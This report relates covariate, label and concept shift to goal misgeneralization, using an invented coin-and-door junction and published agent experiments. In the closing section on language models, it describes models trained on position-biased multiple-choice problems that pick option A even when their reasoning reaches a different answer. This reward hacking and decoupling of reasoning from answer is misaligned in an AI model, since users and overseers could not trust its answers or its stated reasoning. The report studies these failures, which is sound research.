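# Covariate, label and concept shift compared with goal misgeneralization

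## What are the three shift categories, and what is goal misgeneralization?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that a machine learning system learns from and the data it receives in use. For example, a model that learned to recognise animals from photographs may later have to sort cartoons, and a blood test developed on students may be used on elderly patients. Statisticians sort these differences into covariate shift, label shift and concept shift, according to which part of the relation between inputs and correct outputs has changed. Goal misgeneralization, a term from research on agents that learn by trial and error, describes how an agent behaves after such a change. The agent stays competent in the new setting but uses that competence to pursue an outcome its designers did not intend, even though they rewarded the right outcome throughout training.

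### Inputs, outputs and three kinds of change

Take a system that receives an input X and has to produce an output, and let Y stand for the correct output. For an email filter, X is the message and Y is either "spam" or "not spam". The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every pairing of an input with a correct output. It can be split in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

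In the first split, P(X) is how often each kind of message appears, and P(Y|X) is the probability that a message with given content is spam. In the second, P(Y) is the overall share of spam, and P(X|Y) is how often each kind of message appears within spam and within ordinary mail. Both splits are valid for any joint distribution.

Much of the current terminology goes back to *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). They had found researchers using different names for the same idea and the same name for different ideas. They use "dataset shift" as the umbrella term for any case where P(X,Y) differs between training and use. Many papers call the two distributions "source" and "target", but "training distribution" and "deployment distribution" are plainer names.

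Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast change, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian".

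Label shift, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) uses the usual example of infectious disease, where prevention lowers the share of people infected but the disease still produces the same symptoms. Suppose that 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. When half of all patients are infected, a patient with a fever has a 90% chance of being infected. If prevention cuts the infected share to 10%, that chance falls to 50%, so P(Y|X) changes even though the disease and its symptoms have not.

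Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, whose names vary across the United States, so a translation system would need different words for the same drink in different places. In the chapter's more drastic example, the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same, so nobody could detect the change from the inputs alone.

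### Causes, names and gaps

Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the categories to the direction of cause and effect. In some problems the inputs X cause the output Y, as when what a customer does with a credit card determines whether there is fraud. In others Y causes X, as when a disease causes symptoms. The direction matters because causes can become more or less frequent while the process that turns them into effects stays the same. Such a change is a covariate shift when X causes Y, and a label shift, which they call prior probability shift, when Y causes X. They allow each shift only in problems with that causal direction.

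Their concept shift is narrower than the definition above. They require P(Y|X) to change while P(X) stays fixed if X causes Y, and P(X|Y) to change while P(Y) stays fixed if Y causes X. They set aside cases where both factors change at once as rarer and "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve". Souza, dos Reis and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data*, see no reason to think such cases are rare, and count them as concept shift too. For instance, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change if every measurement moves up by two units. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, also use "Y|X shift" and "concept shift" as synonyms, with no condition on P(X). The rest of this report uses this broad sense, in which the fever example is both a label shift and a concept shift.

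The names for these shifts are not settled. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists seven alternatives to "prior probability shift", including "target shift", "global drift" and "class-prior change". In research on data streams, "concept drift" commonly means any change in distribution. Definitions also differ. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues, 2025), a paper on traffic lights, defines label shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) held fixed, which is not the case in the fever example. Hodge and colleagues group label shift and concept shift together as "semantic shift", and depict label shift as the arrival of a new class. Checking which conditional distribution an author holds fixed is safer than relying on the name.

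González and colleagues tabulate the standard definitions by how P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) behave, and several cells are blank. The usual definition of covariate shift doesn't specify whether P(Y) or P(X|Y) changes, and that of label shift doesn't specify whether P(X) or P(Y|X) changes. González and colleagues fill the gaps with their own assumptions. For example, they assume that P(X|Y) must change under covariate shift, because covariate shift and label shift can otherwise overlap. If two classes never share an input, each input determines its label, and making one class more common is both a covariate shift and a label shift, since it changes P(X) and P(Y) but leaves P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) unchanged.

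The category also depends on what counts as the input. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) shows that a covariate shift can stop being one when some of the input information is dropped. Suppose that 10% of young patients with a cough and 40% of old ones are infected, in both training and deployment. If X includes both age and cough, a change in the age mix is a covariate shift. If X leaves out age, and 80% of coughing patients are young in training but only 20% in deployment, the infection rate among coughing patients rises from 16% to 34%. Leaving out age doesn't change the patients, but P(Y|X) now differs between training and deployment. Label shift remains label shift when the same information is dropped.

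For a finite list of situations, the support of a distribution is the set of situations with non-zero probability. For continuous inputs, Chen and Xia give the general definition, under which a point belongs to the support if every open region around it has positive probability. P(Y|X) has no determinate value at inputs outside the support. If a clinic's training data contain no children, they do not fix any probability of infection for a coughing child, so the question of whether that probability changed in deployment has no answer. Chen and Xia show that the usual measure of concept shift becomes arbitrary in this situation. A common repair for covariate shift also fails. It weights each training example by its probability in deployment divided by its probability in training, and this weight would have to be infinite where the training probability is zero.

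### Agents, rewards and regret

The three categories come from problems where each input has a correct output that someone can write down. In reinforcement learning, an agent instead learns from the consequences of its actions, without being given correct outputs. At each step the agent is in a state, such as a position in a maze, and takes an action, such as a step to the left. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the agent picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counted for less, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) fits reinforcement learning into the scheme of inputs and outputs by treating states, or histories of observations, as the inputs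 and actions as the outputs.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, supply two more terms. A level is one complete configuration of the environment, such as one maze layout, so that a training distribution and a deployment distribution are probabilities over levels. The expected regret of a policy in a level is the shortfall in its expected return:

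regret = expected return of the best policy in that level − expected return of the policy in question

A policy with zero regret does as well as any policy could in that level, even if the level offers little reward.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of goal misgeneralization uses CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to play it from the screen's pixels. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10, the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so the agent cannot just memorise a sequence of moves. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

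For the test, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still dealt capably with the obstacles. It generally ignored the coin, however, and ran on to the end of the level. Since such an agent sometimes hits the coin by accident, they worked out how often a policy that treats the coin as invisible would collect it. The real agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that, so it was not wholly indifferent to coins, but "move right" describes its behaviour much better than "get the coin". (Random placement in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved matters.)

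The reward in this experiment was correct, since the agent received it for reaching the coin, the intended goal, and never for reaching the wall. Goal misgeneralization therefore differs from the more familiar problem in which designers reward the wrong thing and the agent learns to do it. "Move right" was a proxy goal, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour in some deployment situations. Informally, goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent keeps its capabilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. The formal definitions differ in how they establish that an agent has a goal at all.

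Capability misgeneralization is the simpler failure, in which the agent stops acting competently toward any goal. Shah and colleagues show both this and goal misgeneralization in one three-dimensional world, where an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it can learn by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and collected one negative reward after another. The competent failure was worse, because an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

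Capability misgeneralization and goal misgeneralization also respond differently to improvements in the agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two separate learned models, one of how the world responds to its actions and one of what is rewarding. A better world model should reduce capability misgeneralization. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more skilfully toward the wrong goal.

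### A junction with a coin and a door

CoinRun is too complex for exact arithmetic, so a smaller invented example helps. An agent stands at a junction and turns left or right. A coin lies on one side, and the agent earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. A door is always on the right and gives no reward. The coin is on the right in 99% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels.

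We can compare three policies. The coin-follower turns toward the coin, the door-follower turns toward the door wherever the coin is, and the random turner goes left or right with equal probability. Each level has exactly one correct turn, so we can count errors as we would for an email filter. A policy's error is the share of levels in which it misses the coin.

| Policy | Training error | Deployment error |
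|---|---|---|
| Coin-follower | 0% | 0% |
| Door-follower | 1% | 50% |
| Random turner | 50% | 50% |

The best policy gets a reward of 1 in every level, so a policy's regret is 1 in levels where it misses the coin and 0 in the others. Its average regret therefore equals its error rate.

The levels with the coin on the left are what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call distinguishing levels, meaning that the best behaviour for the proxy goal, going to the door, is clearly poor for the intended one. They make up 1% of training and 50% of deployment. In the other levels, the coin-follower and the door-follower make the same turn and earn the same reward. Over 10,000 training levels, the door-follower misses the coin about 100 times, so it is easy to mistake for a coin-follower that occasionally errs. In deployment, it misses the coin as often as the random turner does, but it reaches the door every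 time, while the random turner reaches it in half the levels.

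## Which category does a proxy-goal failure fall into?

When the door-follower moves from training to deployment, its error rises from 1% to 50%. The change in levels behind this failure can count as covariate shift, label shift or concept shift, depending on what we call X and Y. We invented the junction example, so the calculations on it in this section, and the arguments based on them, are our own. We cite published results by author.

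### Three readings of the junction

Let X be the full view, including both the coin and the door, and let Y be the correct turn. The door is always on the right, so only two views occur, one with the coin on the left and one with it on the right. The coin is on the left in 1% of training views and 50% of deployment views, so P(X) changes. This is a covariate shift because P(Y|X) stays fixed, since the agent should always turn toward the coin.

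Now let X be only the side the door is on, and let Y still be the correct turn. The door is on the right in every level, so P(X) doesn't change. But P(coin on the right | door on the right) falls from 0.99 to 0.5, which makes this a concept shift.

For the remaining reading, let Y be the side the coin is on and X the resulting view. The coin's position causes the view, much as a disease causes symptoms. P(Y) changes because the coin is on the right in 99% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels. Each side can produce only one view, so P(X|Y) stays fixed and the change is a label shift.

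The covariate-shift and label-shift readings describe the same joint distribution. The correct turn is always toward the coin, so "correct turn" and "coin's side" take the same value in every level, and P(X,Y) is the same whichever of them we call Y. Covariate shift and label shift both hold here, as they do for two classes that never share an input. Tasche gives a more general rule that if the input determines the label, and the rule linking them stays the same, every change of distribution leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. So for an agent that sees everything the correct action depends on, calling a change "covariate shift" means little more than that the rule linking inputs to labels hasn't changed. Label shift also requires the mix of views within each label to stay the same. The junction meets that condition only because there is a single view for each side the coin can be on.

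In most problems, the choice between the two names matters. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, points out that someone who has deployment inputs without labels cannot know in advance which of the two shifts has occurred, and that models built on the two assumptions tend to give markedly different estimates. One way to choose is by the direction of cause and effect, a criterion Tasche takes from the statistician Amos Storkey. At the junction, however, both assumptions lead to the correct estimate that the coin is on the right in half of the deployment levels.

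### A door on a random side

The example is a little too simple if the door never moves, because X, the side the door is on, is then constant and carries no information about the coin. P(Y|X) is just P(Y), and the fall from 0.99 to 0.5 only reflects a change in how often the coin is on the right. P(X|Y) is constant too, so even the door-only reading is a label shift as well as a concept shift. González and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that P(X) changes whenever there is a label shift. If P(X) stayed the same, the two classes would produce indistinguishable inputs, and nobody could learn to tell them apart.

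Suppose instead that the door is on the left or the right with equal probability, in both training and deployment. The coin is on the same side as the door in 99% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels. The door-follower's error is still 1% in training and 50% in deployment.

| Level | Share of training | Share of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Door right, coin right | 49.5% | 25% |
| Door left, coin left | 49.5% | 25% |
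| Door right, coin left | 0.5% | 25% |
| Door left, coin right | 0.5% | 25% |

If X is the full view and Y is the correct turn, this is still a covariate shift, because the four views change in frequency but the correct turn for each stays the same. If X is the door's side, it is still a concept shift, because P(coin on the right | door on the right) falls from 0.99 to 0.5 while the door is still on the right in half of cases.

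The label-shift reading no longer applies, because the coin is now on the right in 50% of levels in both distributions, so P(Y) doesn't change. P(X|Y) does change, because among levels with the coin on the right, the door is also on the right in 99% of cases in training and 50% in deployment. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) call this combination "anti-causal features shift" in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, and give the example of imaging machines that produce different pictures of the same disease. The combination also fits the narrower definition of concept shift from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, but not the broad one, because P(Y|X) still doesn't change.

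The moving door also gives the door-only reading more substance. Tasche studies a family of shifts, called factorizable joint shift, in which the probability of each input-label pair is multiplied by one factor that depends on the input and another that depends on the label. Covariate shift and label shift both belong to this family. Tasche shows that, with two labels, a shift that leaves P(X) and P(Y) fixed and changes only the dependence between X and Y does not. If X is the door's side, the junction with a moving door is such a shift. Levels with the door and coin on the same side become about half as common (0.25/0.495), and levels with them on opposite sides become 50 times as common (0.25/0.005). No combination of a factor for the door's side and a factor for the coin's side produces that pattern, so we can't describe this concept shift as a mixture of covariate shift and label shift.

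The same levels show label shift again if we rename the turns. Let X be the full view, and let Y be "toward the door" or "away from the door" instead of "right" or "left". The correct turn is toward the door in 99% of training levels and 50% of deployment levels, so P(Y) changes. P(X|Y) stays fixed because, for each value of Y, half the levels have everything on the left and half have everything on the right, in both training and deployment.

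González and colleagues describe a related effect in ecology. Researchers who estimate plankton populations often group many species into a few broad classes. If one species multiplies, the typical appearance of its class changes, so P(X|Y) changes. If the labels were species, the same event would be a label shift.

### The case for covariate shift

In the usual examples of goal misgeneralization, the reward rule is the same in deployment as in training. The agent at the junction just meets some kinds of level more often than before. This favours covariate shift. Abdel Sadek and colleagues set up the problem this way, with the true goal and the proxy goal fixed and only the distribution of levels changing. In what they call a proxy-distinguishing distribution shift, distinguishing levels have probability α in training and a higher probability β in deployment. At the junction, α is 0.01 and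 β is 0.5. They focus mainly on cases where α is very close to zero, so the agent is likely to learn the proxy, and β is very close to one, so the proxy does the most damage.

Another advantage of defining the shift over levels is that the distribution of levels doesn't depend on the agent's actions. In a longer task, the states an agent visits do depend on its actions, so two agents in the same maze can have quite different distributions of inputs.

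A proxy-goal failure fits covariate shift only if the effects of actions stay fixed along with the reward rule, because the correct action depends on both. Both stay fixed at the junction, but Langosco and colleagues include changes in the transition dynamics, the rule by which the environment responds to actions, among the shifts an agent may face. Suppose someone swaps the agent's controls, so that the command for "left" now turns it right. The coin is still worth 1, but the correct command is now reversed for every view, so P(Y|X) changes even when X is the full view.

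It also needs some training levels in which the coin and the door are apart. The original CoinRun training had none. If we likewise put the junction's coin on the door's side in every training level, views with the two apart lie outside the training support, and the training distribution doesn't determine the correct turn for them. The designers can still work out the correct turn from the reward rule, but the claim that "P(Y|X) did not change" then rests on their knowledge of that rule, not on the training data.

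A theorem by Tasche makes this more precise. Suppose that P(Y|X) is the same in training and deployment for the full input, and we then drop part of the input. P(Y|X) is guaranteed to stay the same for every deployment distribution within the training support if and only if the reduced input gives the same label probabilities in training as the full input did. If 1% of training levels distinguish the coin from the door, the door's side fails this condition, because it gives a probability of 0.99 where the full input gives 0 or 1. If no training levels distinguish them, the door's side meets the condition and is a perfect substitute for the coin in training. However, the theorem doesn't apply to levels where the two separate, because those levels are outside the training support.

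Chen and Xia propose a measure of concept shift that avoids the problem of support. It pairs training inputs with deployment inputs so that the paired inputs are as close together as possible overall, then averages how much the correct outputs differ within the pairs. We can apply it to the full view at the junction with the fixed door, counting opposite turns as a difference of 1 and leaving out a smoothing term. If the coin is on the right in all training levels, the half of deployment views with the coin on the left can only pair with training views that call for the opposite turn, so the measured concept shift is 0.5. If the coin is on the left in 1% of training levels, it is 0.49. The measure barely changes between the two cases, but under the standard definition the second is clearly covariate shift and the first can't be classified. The measured concept shift is also large in the second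 case even though P(Y|X) is exactly the same in training and deployment, so the measure captures something somewhat different from concept shift as usually defined.

### The case for concept shift

The door-follower's behaviour depends only on where the door is, not on where the coin is. The door's position was an excellent sign of where the reward was in training, but it is no help in finding the reward in deployment. For this agent, the failure is better described as a change in the meaning of the feature it relied on than as some views becoming more common.

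The door's side can reasonably serve as X. A neural network bases its output on an internal representation of its raw input, and Chen and Xia let X stand for either the raw input or such a representation. Tasche's result about dropped information also applies to representations, so the same shift can be a covariate shift in the pixels and a concept shift a few layers later.

Under the door-only reading, the failure at the junction counts as concept shift even though no label changed its meaning, because the definition in terms of P(Y|X) doesn't specify a reason for the change. *Environment and Distribution Shift* introduces concept shift as a change in the definitions of labels, such as the diagnostic criteria for mental illness. The designers of the junction, however, wanted the coin all along and never defined success as reaching a door. Butler and colleagues list several possible reasons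 for a change in P(Y|X): the process that produces Y may have changed, a hidden common cause of X and Y may have become more or less frequent, or the way the data were selected may have distorted the relation. These all look the same in the statistics but call for different remedies, so the door-only reading is correct as a statement about probabilities but doesn't tell the designers what happened.

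A more serious difficulty is that we chose X by looking at the agent. If we did the same for the coin-follower, X would be the coin's side, and P(Y|X) would be 1 for the correct turn in both distributions. The same levels would then count as a concept shift for one agent but not for the other. The choice of X is also less clear for real agents. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues was not wholly indifferent to coins, so an X that leaves out the coin only approximates what that agent used.

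### When the agent cannot see the coin

Sometimes X leaves something out because the agent has no access to it. Taschin and colleagues discuss traffic-light controllers whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane. As an example of concept shift, they describe how the same count at a junction can lead to a very different situation over the next few minutes once traffic patterns change. The best signal for a given count may then change too, even if the controller's reward rule stays the same.

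In the coin-and-door example, suppose a wall hides the coin until the agent has turned, and in deployment the door is on a random side. P(correct turn is right | door on the right) then falls from 0.99 in training to 0.5 in deployment. This time nobody had to choose the door as X, because it is all the agent can see. This is the most convincing case for concept shift, but it is less clear that the agent has a goal problem. Going to the door is the best available policy in training, and in deployment no policy that sees only the door can find the coin more than half of the time.

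The published definitions differ on this case. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that it could do so after a little further tuning. No amount of tuning would help an agent that can't see the coin, so under their definition this is a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues require only that the agent act in a goal-directed way and earn low reward. The door-follower does both, so under their definition this is goal misgeneralization.

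Such concept shifts are arguably covariate shifts with a variable missing. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (Michel, 2021) traces a version of this idea to Widmer and Kubat, who in 1996 attributed concept shift to some "unknown context". In one of Michel's examples, a system judges whether a comment is toxic. Some slurs are abusive from most speakers but not within the communities that have reclaimed them, so the right label for the same words depends on who wrote them. Butler and colleagues describe the general pattern, in which a hidden variable U affects both X and Y, and a change in P(U) can alter P(Y|X) even though P(Y|X,U) is constant. If we add U to the input, the shift becomes a covariate shift. This works at the junction, where U is the coin's side.

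Adding a hidden variable U to the input removes a concept shift only if P(Y|X,U) is constant. Adding one hidden variable while others remain hidden can create a concept shift. At the junction with the moving door, an agent that sees nothing faces no shift, because the chance that the coin is on the right is 50% in both distributions. If the agent sees the door, there is a concept shift. If it also sees the coin, there is a covariate shift instead.

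The reply also fails when the rule for correct actions changes. If someone swaps the agent's controls, no further information about the coin, the door or anything else in the level will make P(Y|X) the same in training and deployment. We could add a variable that records whether the controls are normal or swapped. But then every training input has the value "normal" and every deployment input has the value "swapped", so the two distributions have no inputs in common. Tasche observes that any two such distributions satisfy the formal definition of covariate shift, because we can choose matching values of P(Y|X) outside the training support. However, we can't learn those values from the training data. So the claim that a hidden variable always restores covariate shift is true only if we allow variables that make it trivial.

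### Same shift, different policies

Covariate, label and concept shift each describe a pair of distributions. A policy that follows the coin and one that follows the door face the same pair, but only the one that follows the door fails. Facts about the distributions therefore can't identify a case of goal misgeneralization without some information about the policy.

The published accounts of the failure are consistent with this. Shah and colleagues start from two settings of a model's parameters that both do well in training but behave differently in the test. Training may produce either one, depending on the learning method's biases and on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. Langosco and colleagues formally define the failure for a policy in a test environment. They stress that a proxy that differs from the intended goal is necessary for the failure but not sufficient,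 because the agent may still learn the intended goal.

*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, also defines the failure through the policy. The agent maximises some other reward in both the training and test environments, but this also maximises the true reward only in the training environments. Read strictly, this definition would exclude the door-follower, which misses the coin in 1% of training levels. The definition fits the junction only if "maximises" can mean "nearly maximises".

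Knowing the shift's category and the policy is still not enough to tell whether the policy's error will rise. Suppose the coin is on the door's side in 99% of training levels and 99.9% of deployment levels. With the full view as X, this is a covariate shift, just like the fall to 50%, but the door-follower's error drops from 1% to 0.1%. Its error rises only if distinguishing levels become more common. The proxy-distinguishing shift of Abdel Sadek and colleagues captures this because its definition refers to both goals. The term is much more informative than "covariate shift", though the coin-follower can still go through such a shift without losing any reward.

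Goal misgeneralization can't be equated with concept shift even if the categories are defined relative to the features a policy uses, because a concept shift in those features can also reduce a policy's error. A fourth policy, the door-avoider, always turns away from the door. It uses the same feature as the door-follower and faces the same concept shift, but its error falls from 99% in training to 50% in deployment.

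## Do the documented cases share one category?

Most of the published cases are covariate shifts, if X is everything the agent observes and Y is the correct action under the intended goal. But in nearly all of them, the situations that expose the failure lie outside the training support. Several cases fit no single category. The experimenters mostly write about distribution shift in general, so we sorted the cases below ourselves.

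### Cheese, gems and keys

Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes as well as in CoinRun. In one maze task, a mouse has to find a piece of cheese, which was in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they put the cheese at random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored agents in their own version of the task for reaching the corner, and concluded that the failing agents could still get there. This is a covariate shift, because the correct route leads to the cheese wherever it is. However, mazes with the cheese elsewhere lie outside the training support. The case corresponds to a junction where the coin is on the door's side in all training levels instead of 99% of them.

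Langosco and colleagues then trained agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner. Agents found randomly placed cheese more often as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Less variety was enough in Shah and colleagues' version of CoinRun, where agents trained with coins in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. Coins in the other four-fifths were still outside the training support, so being outside the support doesn't by itself cause the failure.

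In another maze, the target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so the agent could not rely on its position. In testing, Langosco and colleagues replaced it with a yellow gem and a red line, which forced the agent to choose between colour and shape. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem).

The training reward doesn't settle which object is correct. A reward for reaching a yellow line is consistent with wanting yellow things, wanting lines, or wanting only yellow lines. In the cheese case, the designers could apply their reward rule unchanged to new positions. Here they must first decide which object is correct, and until they do, there is no correct action and so no P(Y|X) to compare. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines,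 and *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a re-examination of the experiment, sets the same condition. It also reports that an agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so reaching an object is only rough evidence of wanting it.

The preference for colour isn't general either. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects that came in three colours and four shapes, then tested them on 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes they had never seen. The agents' choices were fairly coherent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score per object for each agent correctly predicted which object that agent would reach more often. But shape tended to matter more than colour, the opposite of the yellow-gem result. Both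 experiments test agents on new combinations of familiar features, so the category of shift can't explain the difference in outcome. It must come from something else, such as the particular objects or the way the network learns.

In Keys and Chests, the agent picks up keys, uses one for each chest it opens, and earns a reward only for opening chests. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless and the detours took time. Occasionally it tried to collect the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

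Training and test situations don't overlap, even though only the ratio of keys to chests changed. Opening a chest uses up one chest and one key, so the difference between the two numbers stays the same throughout a level. Counting the keys in the inventory, a training level that starts with 3 keys and 6 chests always has 3 more chests than keys, while a test level that starts with 6 keys and 3 chests always has 3 more keys than chests. This is another covariate shift outside the training support. If X is just the sight of a key, it is a concept shift, because every key could open a chest in training but only half of them could in the test.

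### Shifts that the agent brings about

Shah and colleagues designed Monster Gridworld, a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for collecting an apple and loses 1 point for colliding with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best policy is to focus on shields while there are monsters and on apples once the monsters are gone.

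Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested them all on 200 steps. Agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200, although picking up a shield earned no reward. The failure was partial, since the behaviour of the 25-step agents lay somewhere between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were present. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200.

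The test keeps the same distribution of starting layouts as training and changes only the length of the episode. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but after that a trained agent has often destroyed them all, and it faces a situation that it rarely or never met in training. So there is no covariate shift if we define the distributions over starting layouts, but there is one if we define them over the states that the agent visits. Those states shift toward grids without monsters, where a shield is useless however long the episode lasts.

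There may be some concept shift as well. The agents observe the grid and how many shields they have, but not the time left. While monsters remain, a shield may be worth more in a long episode than in a short one, so the best move for the same observation could change. But this would be a reason to collect more shields, so it wouldn't explain why the agents collected too many.

If we define the shift over states, we need to know the policy before we can classify it, which wasn't necessary at the junction. For example, an agent that dodged the monsters without destroying any would never see a grid without monsters.

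Tree Gridworld doesn't even have a separate test phase. The agent learns continually on a 10-by-10 grid with up to 10 trees, and earns 1 point for each tree it chops. With n trees standing, the probability that a new one appears is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log(11))

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees, 9% with one tree and one in a million with none, so the best policy is to chop less when trees are scarce.

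At first the agent acts at random and rarely chops anything, so there are usually 10 trees. As it learns to chop, its reward rises until it has cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the grid it learns from. It then gets almost no reward for a long period before it learns to spare the last few trees, and eventually it keeps six to nine standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth probability to zero, the trees never came back.

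Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as training data, so the training distribution here changes with every step. Just before the collapse, grids with few trees are still unfamiliar to the agent, but the reward and the regrowth rule have not changed, so this is a covariate shift. However, the same is true whenever a learning agent reaches a state it has seldom visited, including when nothing goes wrong.

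It is also debatable whether this agent has the wrong goal. It had little experience of how slowly a sparse forest regrows, so it may have cut too many trees because it could not foresee the consequences. The agent's slow recovery also suggests that it lacked the capability that Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization, though it may have spent some of that time waiting for trees to regrow.

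### The unreliable partner

Shah and colleagues took the agent that followed its partner into repeated penalties from a project on how agents learn from each other. It was not built to demonstrate a failure. In training, the partner sometimes dropped out partway, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order in which to visit the spheres. In the test, no partner dropped out, and the misleading partner, which they call an "anti-expert", always went to a wrong sphere next.

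The category of this shift changes within a single episode. Until the first penalty, everything the agent sees may be something it could have seen in training, but the partner's path now leads to the wrong sphere. That is a concept shift even if X includes everything the agent has observed, and the agent could avoid the first mistake only by luck.

The agent also observes its past rewards, so the first penalty is evidence that the partner is unreliable. Under the same reward rule as before, the correct response is to stop following the partner and explore. From then on, the failure fits covariate shift, but with inputs outside the training support, because following the partner to its next sphere never led to a penalty in training.

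Shah and colleagues object only to what the agent did after the penalty. In their account of the intended behaviour, the agent also follows the partner to the first wrong sphere, but then starts exploring. The partner's reliability is a hidden variable, like the coin behind the wall, except that the agent can discover it by acting.

### Language models

The remaining experiment by Shah and colleagues used a prompted language model and no reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as "x + y − 3". Each example expression contained exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before answering. When the new expression was "6 + 2", Gopher output "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user replied.

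Shah and colleagues describe the proxy goal as asking at least one question before answering. The ten examples in the prompt serve as the training data, and expressions with zero, one or three unknowns are all outside their support. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. It had to ask something anyway, so the proxy goal did not conflict with the intended goal. The prompt also included a sentence saying that the computer gives the value once it knows all the variables. That sentence determined the correct response to "6 + 2" even though the examples did not, which makes this a covariate shift.

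Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) report a closer language-model counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They used reinforcement learning to train models on multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Training rewarded only correct answers. Even so, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A on about 99% of the test problems and got only 26% right. It got about 67% right when the options had also been shuffled in training. Some larger models kept most of their accuracy despite the biased training.

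The models could still do some of the mathematics. In one problem, Qwen2.5-3B correctly calculated the answer as 2, which was option D, but chose A. A second language model, used as a judge, flagged this mismatch between sound reasoning and a wrong choice in about 66% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers. A stricter check, which looked only for the correct number in the reasoning, found it in 19%. Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for another 200 steps with shuffled options. Some recovered, but two of the three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A for about 84% of 50 questions on other subjects.

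All three categories apply here, much as they do at the junction. If X is the whole problem, the shift is a covariate shift, because the rule for the correct answer stays the same. If X is only the position of an option, the shift is a concept shift, because the chance that option A is correct falls from 100% to about 25%. If Y is the correct letter, the shift looks like a label shift, because P(Y) changes while problems with the answer A are of the same kind as before. But P(X|Y) is undefined in training for B, C and D, which were never correct, so the case fits Hodge and colleagues' description of label shift as the arrival of new classes better than the standard definition.

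Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built a case where almost nothing changes between training and test. They taught a small model to imitate two invented characters. Alice answers questions marked "Distribution: A" and refuses those marked "Distribution: B", and Bob does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on questions marked A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%. On the same questions marked B, it fell from 40% to zero, because the model always behaved like Alice and refused. Barzdukas and colleagues argue that this is poorly described as a loss of capability, since the questions are identical.

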